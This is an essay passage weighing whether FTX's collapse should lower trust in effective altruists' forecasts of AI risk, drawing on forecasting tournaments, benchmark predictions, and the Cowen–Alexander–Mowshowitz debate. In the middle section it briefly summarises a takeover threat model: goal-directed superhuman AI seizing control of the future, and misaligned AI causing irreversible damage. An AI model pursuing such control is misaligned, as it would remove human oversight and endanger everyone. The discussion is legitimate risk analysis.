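Underrating a risk that one has considered calls for a smaller update. The Metaculus forecasters and the commenter who estimated 5 per cent asked the right question but gave too low an answer. Nobody can tell from a single outcome whether 5 per cent was a bad estimate or a good one followed by bad luck.

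The leaders who had heard the warnings could not have known about a fraud that had not started, but if TIME's sources are right, they knew that several colleagues thought Bankman-Fried was dishonest and careless with money. Even a one-in-five chance that these colleagues were right would have justified asking for an independent board or for money in advance, and declining to vouch for him in public.

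This was more a failure of governance than of prediction. A leader may estimate the chance of a scandal accurately and still take the money if no one is responsible for refusing it. One of TIME's sources, who had worked closely with MacAskill, said nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he had not been so rich. An early Alameda employee told the magazine that his standing in the movement discouraged people from speaking out, especially if they hoped to work in it later. A Forum user had set up a prediction market and done a little digging, but saw no way to act on the suspicions. Better forecasting would not have helped any of them much. The former employee who answered TIME wanted checks that run by default, without waiting for someone to become nearly certain that something is wrong, which is close to Cowen's advice to invest in good institutions.

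But calling the warnings a rumour was also a judgment about evidence, and apparently a poor one. People who discount bad news about a friend and donor may also discount other dangers that come from friends and donors. The 80 per cent chance that good judges would have missed the fraud, used in the first case of the worked example, is reasonable for effective altruists who had heard nothing, but it looks too high for the handful who had been warned.

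### The forecasting tournament

Cowen's inference also requires that people who are better at predicting near events tend to be better at predicting humanity's future. The best test of this so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June 2022 until 31 October, two days before CoinDesk published its story about Alameda.

The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions, and 89 experts, most of them specialists in a particular risk. They first forecast alone, then argued in teams and revised their forecasts. They could win money for persuasive reasoning as well as for accuracy. Because waiting until 2100 to award prizes was impractical, the organisers scored the long-range questions by how well each participant predicted the other participants' answers.

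According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. They were furthest apart on AI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up those results with the institute, gives medians of 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters for extinction caused by AI. (Extinction here included a fall in population to below 5,000.)

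Months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the far future but not for the near future. They considered this consistent with people seeking to confirm their existing beliefs when no result is likely to embarrass them. If that is the explanation, it supports Cowen's doubts. But someone who sincerely believes AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses human ability would give the same pattern of forecasts.

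Participants who predicted other people's answers well tended to give lower estimates of risk. Hadshar advised caution in concluding from this that better forecasters worry less, because the superforecasters got their higher scores by predicting one another's answers, and they are a fairly small social group.

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known, so the Forecasting Research Institute could measure accuracy directly. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and far more accurate than educated members of the public. Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue. The correlations between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero.

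In these data, then, a poor short-range record doesn't indicate whether someone's estimate of existential risk is too high or too low. This is a problem for anyone who cites FTX as a reason to think the risk is small, but less so for Cowen, who said only that he trusted the predictions less. Suppose the true risk were 1 per cent, and that good forecasters gave answers between 0.5 and 2 per cent while poor ones gave answers between 0.1 and 10 per cent. Both groups could have a median of 1 per cent, with no correlation between skill and estimate, yet the good forecasters would be much closer to the truth. The institute's check could not detect this difference in accuracy.

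The tournament also gave its participants a list of questions, so it did not measure their ability to think of questions themselves. The most common failure over FTX was that people did not think to ask.

Readers of the institute's announcement quoted its finding that about 42 per cent of the experts, but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had been to an effective altruism meetup. The experts, who had stronger ties to the movement as a group, forecast near-term events as well as the superforecasters did. This is only weak evidence about effective altruists' forecasting skill, since those among the experts may have done better or worse than the other experts.

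### The record on AI

Forecasts of AI progress bear on AI risk more directly than anything about a crypto exchange. The institute compared the probabilities that each group had given in 2022 to what AI systems then achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students:

| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
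|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. They gave the Olympiad result a 2.3 per cent chance, almost the same as the 2 per cent that Metaculus users gave to a default at FTX. Few people would conclude from the Olympiad miss that superforecasters cannot forecast, and it would be odd to treat a similar miss over FTX as more damning. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But they are far from independent, because the same general improvement in AI models lay behind all of them, so the combined evidence is probably not much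 stronger than that from a single result.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* later reviewed forecasts from a group closer to the people whose judgment Cowen's critics and defenders argue about. Three-quarters of its 421 forecasters gave more than a 10 per cent chance that AI able to do every job better than people would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right on a set of very hard mathematics problems (they predicted 40 per cent solved, and the result was 40.7), a little too high on software repairs (88 against 80.9) and much too low on a cybersecurity test (62 against 82). They expected three leading AI companies to have annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the figure was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important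 problem. One participant wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that their own forecasts had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

This is a respectable record, and not all of its errors were too alarmist. Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

AI specialists still disagree widely about what comes next. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents a panel of AI experts that the institute began surveying in 2025. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. The most confident quarter put the chance at 81 per cent or more, and the least confident quarter at 30 per cent or less.

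The panel also forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. A model had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, both experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's eventual impact, the superforecasters by about twice as much.

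Forecasting how fast AI will advance is a different task from forecasting how dangerous it will be. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent. The gap between them shrank only from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of the disagreement was about what such AI would do once it existed. The experts' better record on benchmarks is little evidence that they are right about that.

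The estimates may also depend on how the question is asked. Readers of the institute's announcement pointed to a finding that members of the public put the risk of extinction about a million times lower when asked for odds rather than a percentage. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who are more used to thinking about such numbers, but nobody had tested this.

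More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, which will show whether accuracy over eight years is more informative than accuracy over three. The extinction forecasts will take much longer to check, and even the outcome in 2100 will do little to decide between them. The superforecasters gave a 99.62 per cent chance that AI will not have wiped out humanity by then, and the AI experts gave 97 per cent. If it has not, the likelihood ratio in favour of the superforecasters will be about 1.03.

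## The same argument in disputes over AI, from 2023 to 2026

Four months after his November post on the Future Fund, Cowen published an essay on AI risk that mentioned neither FTX nor effective altruism. In it, he extended his earlier doubts about one group's ability to predict existential risk to everyone.

### Radical agnosticism

*Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* appeared on Marginal Revolution on 27 March 2023, and The Free Press soon reprinted it as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. Cowen observed that most living Americans have known neither a serious threat to American power nor a truly radical new technology. He thought AI was about to become such a technology. People at the start of printing or of fossil fuels had no real idea what would follow, and he concluded that "no one is good at predicting" the long-term or even medium-term effects of radical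 new technologies. He thought people could predict short-term effects better, though still imperfectly. He included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher best known for warning that AI will kill everyone, among those who cannot see further.

Cowen therefore declined to argue with high estimates of AI risk on their own terms. He recommended "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario, including extinction, is fairly unlikely. He also argued that people who study the question become more pessimistic the longer they reason about the future from scratch, because destruction is easier to describe than a working future.

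Cowen gave separate reasons for going ahead with AI. He wrote that the long calm was ending anyway, so nobody could choose to keep things as they were. He argued that AI could bring immense benefits, help with other existential risks and prolong American leadership. He repeated his St Andrews point about the race with China, and saw no prospect of an international agreement. "We should take the plunge," he wrote, though he still favoured work on alignment and had paid for some of it through Emergent Ventures.

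This claim about unpredictability in general is hard to reconcile with Cowen's inference, which requires that people who judge near dangers well also tend to judge existential risks better. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, good judges of near dangers are no more likely than poor ones to be right about those effects, and failing to foresee FTX's collapse is no evidence about anyone's view of AI. Halstead had reached the same conclusion for the opposite reason, since he thought long study had made effective altruists good at the subject.

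Cowen could reply that both pieces warn against overconfidence, and that people who relied on FTX's money may also rely too much on their own reasoning about the far future. If so, FTX is only an illustration, and the argument depends on the historical examples.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander, who had written the climatologist parody, replied within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He defined the fallacy as reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain and nobody can predict anything about it, it will be fine. Alexander put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33 per cent, so he too thought people would probably survive, but he still considered the argument bad. He could not find a strong version of it, so he tried three possible versions on an imaginary case in which astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

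One version relies on base rates. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone, so the next one probably won't either. Alexander replied that in the human line a more intelligent species has replaced a less intelligent one about a dozen times, wiping it out each time, which gives a base rate near 100 per cent. His history is doubtful, because a species can also disappear by evolving into its successor. But he needed only to show that the choice of comparison requires an argument, and Cowen had not given one.

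Another version of the argument counts scenarios, so that if extinction is one of a hundred things that could happen, its chance is 1 per cent. That figure depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. Cowen may be right that every single scenario is unlikely, but the probability of extinction is the sum of the probabilities of all the futures that end in it, which could still be almost anything. With a hundred equally likely futures, it is 5 per cent if five of them end in extinction and 60 per cent if sixty do.

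In the remaining version, people treat an unproven danger as no danger. Alexander recalled doctors who said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander's own rule is less convincing. He wrote that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent, and that any other figure needs a specific argument. But that number also depends on how one divides the possibilities. If each possibility gets equal weight, extinction has a probability of one half when the options are "extinction" and "no extinction", but one third when they are "extinction", "lasting damage" and "a good outcome". Ignorance alone supports neither 50 per cent nor a figure close to zero.

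Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was closer to Cowen. In *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, he agreed with Cowen about almost every past technology and even about GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, but disagreed about AI that surpasses people. He argued that if people build something faster and more intelligent than themselves that can copy itself, somebody will give it a goal, and the most reliable way to achieve most goals is to take control of the future. He expected most outcomes after that to be terrible by his own values. He therefore considered catastrophe the default and thought a good future would require particular things to go right.

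Mowshowitz listed five disagreements with Cowen:

- how likely particular scenarios of rapid catastrophe are
- whether most of the other possible outcomes are good or bad
- whether anyone can make useful predictions beyond the short term
- whether slowing down, or a deal with China, is really impossible
- whether recent decades were as uneventful as Cowen thought

Cowen's case depends most on the second of these. He treated extinction as one odd possibility among many, but if Mowshowitz is right, most of the possibilities end in extinction. Mowshowitz was also making a prediction, and parts of it could be wrong. Powerful AI systems might not pursue open-ended goals, or people might keep them under control. But these are questions about how AI works, which Cowen had advised his readers not to get drawn into. A commenter on Mowshowitz's response pointed out that engineers can tell that a reactor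 design might melt down even if they can't predict the long-term effects of nuclear power.

Cowen did commit the fallacy in one passage. He wrote that AI risk is on a par with other distant possibilities and so "simply should not impress you very much", which treats ignorance about the risk as a reason not to worry. His decision to go ahead relies instead on the claim that nobody can stop AI, which could justify going ahead even if the risk were large. Mowshowitz illustrated this with numbers he did not endorse. If AI built quickly in America had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and AI built in China had a 75 per cent chance, it might be better for America to build it first. He asked only that nobody treat the 50 per cent as undefined "and therefore almost zero".

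Cowen made a medium-term prediction of his own about a radical technology, since he expected AI's benefits to outweigh its harms considerably. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum shared his doubts about forecasting but thought that anyone who put the chance of catastrophe at even 1 per cent should be highly concerned and want action.

Cowen replied to Alexander, and Alexander responded. Alexander noted in *Open Thread 270* that they were partly arguing about whether he had misunderstood the essay.

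Another reply came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the five people who had resigned from the Future Fund, so Cowen's inference applied directly to him. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, he rejected both shutting AI down and simply pressing ahead with it. He proposed an emergency programme for alignment modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up covid vaccines. Cowen's argument of November 2022 implies that readers should trust Aschenbrenner's view of AI less than other people's, whereas his argument of March 2023 implies that it is about as good as anyone's.

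### A demand for models

By May 2023 Cowen was asking for evidence. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he announced an appearance on the economist's podcast and included a summary of his view that people worried about AI needed a more convincing case and were too willing to empower the state against an uncertain risk. On the podcast he complained that he had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end, and that as far as he could tell nobody had made one in twenty years of discussion. A commenter on LessWrong, a longtime forum for debate about AI risk, thought such a model existed. The model multiplies the probabilities of successive steps: people develop highly capable AI, it is misaligned, it does damage once deployed, and nobody can undo the damage.

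Asking for a model is more reasonable than treating an unproven danger as zero, but it is hard to reconcile with radical agnosticism. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, a model of them would be of little use, and the lack of one would be no reason to worry less.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The non-profit board that controlled OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023. *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*, written the following Monday, names the four directors, out of six, who voted him out: OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. By then more than 500 of about 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned. Sutskever himself had signed it and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.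 Altman soon returned, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

The board gave no detailed reasons for firing Altman. Early reports pointed to discomfort with how fast he was commercialising OpenAI's technology, and many commentators blamed effective altruism. An OpenAI spokesman had said shortly before that none of the directors were effective altruists. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* rejected the spokesman's claim, noting that Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy and that McCauley sat on the British board of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

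The other two, D'Angelo and Sutskever, had weaker ties to effective altruism. For *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, the journalist Garrison Lovely asked long-time effective altruists about D'Angelo, and none of them thought he was one. His name had never come up on the Effective Altruism Forum. Sutskever worried about advanced AI, but people outside the movement have worried about it too, including Alan Turing, as Lovely pointed out. Only two of the four votes therefore came from people with strong ties to the movement, and two votes were not enough to dismiss anyone.

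### A second failure of judgment?

Several writers nevertheless compared OpenAI to FTX. Roberts (2023) wrote in Fortune's *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* that both companies had ties to effective altruism. He admitted that it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed, and mainly predicted that its reputation would suffer. His argument was a hedged form of guilt by association. James Broughel, in Forbes' *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI*, traced the dismissal to the board's worries about AI safety and called the movement's leaders "all too prone to ethical lapses". That is a criticism of their character, and they could be good forecasters even if it were true.

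Two other pieces came closer to Cowen's inference, using particular failures as evidence of a general weakness. Semafor, in an article that Lovely quoted, wrote that effective altruists had a "strange detachment from practical expertise" and that Bankman-Fried, who surrounded himself with them, had ignored accepted norms for judging risky investments. (Lovely complained that Semafor had not disclosed that Bankman-Fried was once its largest outside investor.) *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI* listed "poor judgment" among the traits that increasingly seemed common to the people involved. Unlike Cowen, who questioned whether to believe effective altruists' predictions, Semafor was concerned with how they run organisations.

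In one respect, the OpenAI episode is better evidence than FTX for Cowen's kind of conclusion. The directors were dealing with the control of an AI company, a subject they were supposed to understand, and they misjudged how its staff and main investor would respond. These people were not hidden from them, as the fraud at FTX was. Suppose this failure is 1.5 times as likely if effective altruists judge risk poorly as if they judge it well. Multiplying by the ratio of 1.2 from the cautious version of the earlier example gives 1.8, which would lower a 70 per cent confidence in their judgment to about 56 per cent. This assumes that the failures were independent and that both reflect the group, but half of the votes at OpenAI came from outside it. The doubt would also apply more directly to effective altruists' plans for governing AI than to their estimates of the danger.

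Cowen did not make this argument, and he mentioned neither FTX nor effective altruism in his Bloomberg column of 18 November, *Sam Altman's Ouster and the AI Safety Debate*, which the Bangkok Post (2023) reprinted. He wrote that AI was no more dangerous than supervolcanoes, asteroids or nuclear war, and more likely to lower total existential risk than to raise it, because better science would help against the other dangers. He conceded that nobody can measure this scientifically. He complained that the pessimists had little peer-reviewed research to support their view and that market prices showed no sign of impending doom.

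One remark in the column does resemble his inference from FTX. Cowen said that when he asks AI pessimists whether they have changed their investments to match their beliefs, they almost always say no. As with the Future Fund, he was comparing people's predictions about humanity with how they handled their own affairs. But a bet on catastrophe pays only if markets fall while there is still time to spend the winnings, so a pessimist who expects a sudden end has no reason to make one. Calm markets also offer little reassurance, since FTX's professional investors did not foresee its collapse.

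### Opposite lessons

Alexander soon complained that people talked as if effective altruists had only ever done two things, endorse Bankman-Fried and bungle a coup at OpenAI. He returned to the pair in an essay, *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, part of which bern (2024) reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 18 January. He argued there that critics had drawn contradictory lessons from the two episodes:

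| After FTX | After OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Call out a deceptive chief executive early, even without proof | Don't accuse a chief executive of deception without proof |
| Companies need strong boards | Strong boards are dangerous and should be very careful |
| Stay quiet until a lawyer says it is safe to speak | Tell your side of the story at once |
| Do the plainly right thing and avoid clever schemes | Play corporate politics well or lose |

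Alexander accepted that effective altruists had made mistakes both times. He argued that good judgment about when to challenge a powerful founder comes from looking at many cases, and that people who react as strongly as possible to each disaster will go from one error to the other. He compared them to Americans who were so surprised by the attacks of 11 September 2001 that they saw terrorists everywhere.

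A single event should change beliefs little when people already know of many similar cases. Suppose you know of ten founders whose colleagues accused them of deception, and five were guilty. One more guilty founder raises the rate from 50 per cent to 6 in 11, or about 55 per cent, and an innocent one after that brings it back to 50. If you had known of only two cases, one of them guilty, one more guilty founder would have raised the rate to 67 per cent. Effective altruists had very little experience of depending on one billionaire, so the collapse of FTX could reasonably change their views on that more than Alexander's rule suggests.

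People can also learn more from an event than its outcome. Air-crash investigators learn much from a single crash because they examine what failed. TIME's account of how effective altruist leaders received the warnings about Bankman-Fried is evidence of the same kind.

One reader downvoted the Forum post, calling the excerpt "an annoying strawman" of the criticisms and its attitude to critics counterproductive, though the reader agreed with Alexander's general point. The complaint is fair for at least part of the list. People wanted a board at FTX so that someone would check the accounts, which is compatible with wanting OpenAI's board to explain itself. Two months earlier, Lovely had concluded from both cases that the movement should rely less on exceptional individuals and more on robust institutions. Nobody at FTX could restrain the founder, while OpenAI's board had the formal power to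 do so but could not enforce its decision against a charismatic founder backed by Microsoft. Cowen's post of November 2022 had also recommended investing in good institutions, but it recommended investing in talent as well.

Alexander's rule also limits how much Cowen can infer from FTX, since it was a single event. Cowen would probably not object, because his advice that week was to note the data point and think about something else.

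### 2025 and 2026

Cowen's inference rarely appears in the later disputes. FTX was an early investor in Anthropic, an AI company whose founders had links to effective altruism, and the company's critics could point to that connection. But FTX's investment is no evidence of what anyone at Anthropic can foresee, and it was a good prediction about AI.

Sceptics have mostly criticised the arguments for AI risk. In November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to critics of their work who said it would destroy the world. It concentrated on a new book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. If a prediction is untestable, that is a problem regardless of who makes it or whether they noticed the problems at FTX.

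Cowen has not changed his mind about the danger from AI. In an interview with Jon Baskin in The Point, quoted on the Stanford blog The Book Haven, he said he had never been convinced that AI would rise up and destroy the world. In 2025, under the heading "Modeling errors in AI doom circles", he recommended as "excellent" a critique by the blogger titotal of a model that forecast when AI would reach superhuman ability. The critique is much more directly relevant to AI forecasters than FTX is. In the pigeon-flu example, it would be like a review of someone's earlier pandemic forecasts. But it covers only one model, and forecasters who worried about AI had a respectable record of predicting its recent progress.

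By September 2026, the people making the predictions had changed. Mowshowitz wrote that month in *AI #185* that people were finally admitting they thought AI might kill everyone, and that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic with a public warning had led many more to say so. That same week, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Cowen's inference is a reason to trust the people around the Future Fund less, but not to discount a senator or a former Anthropic employee who reaches the same conclusion, unless that person simply adopted it from effective altruists.
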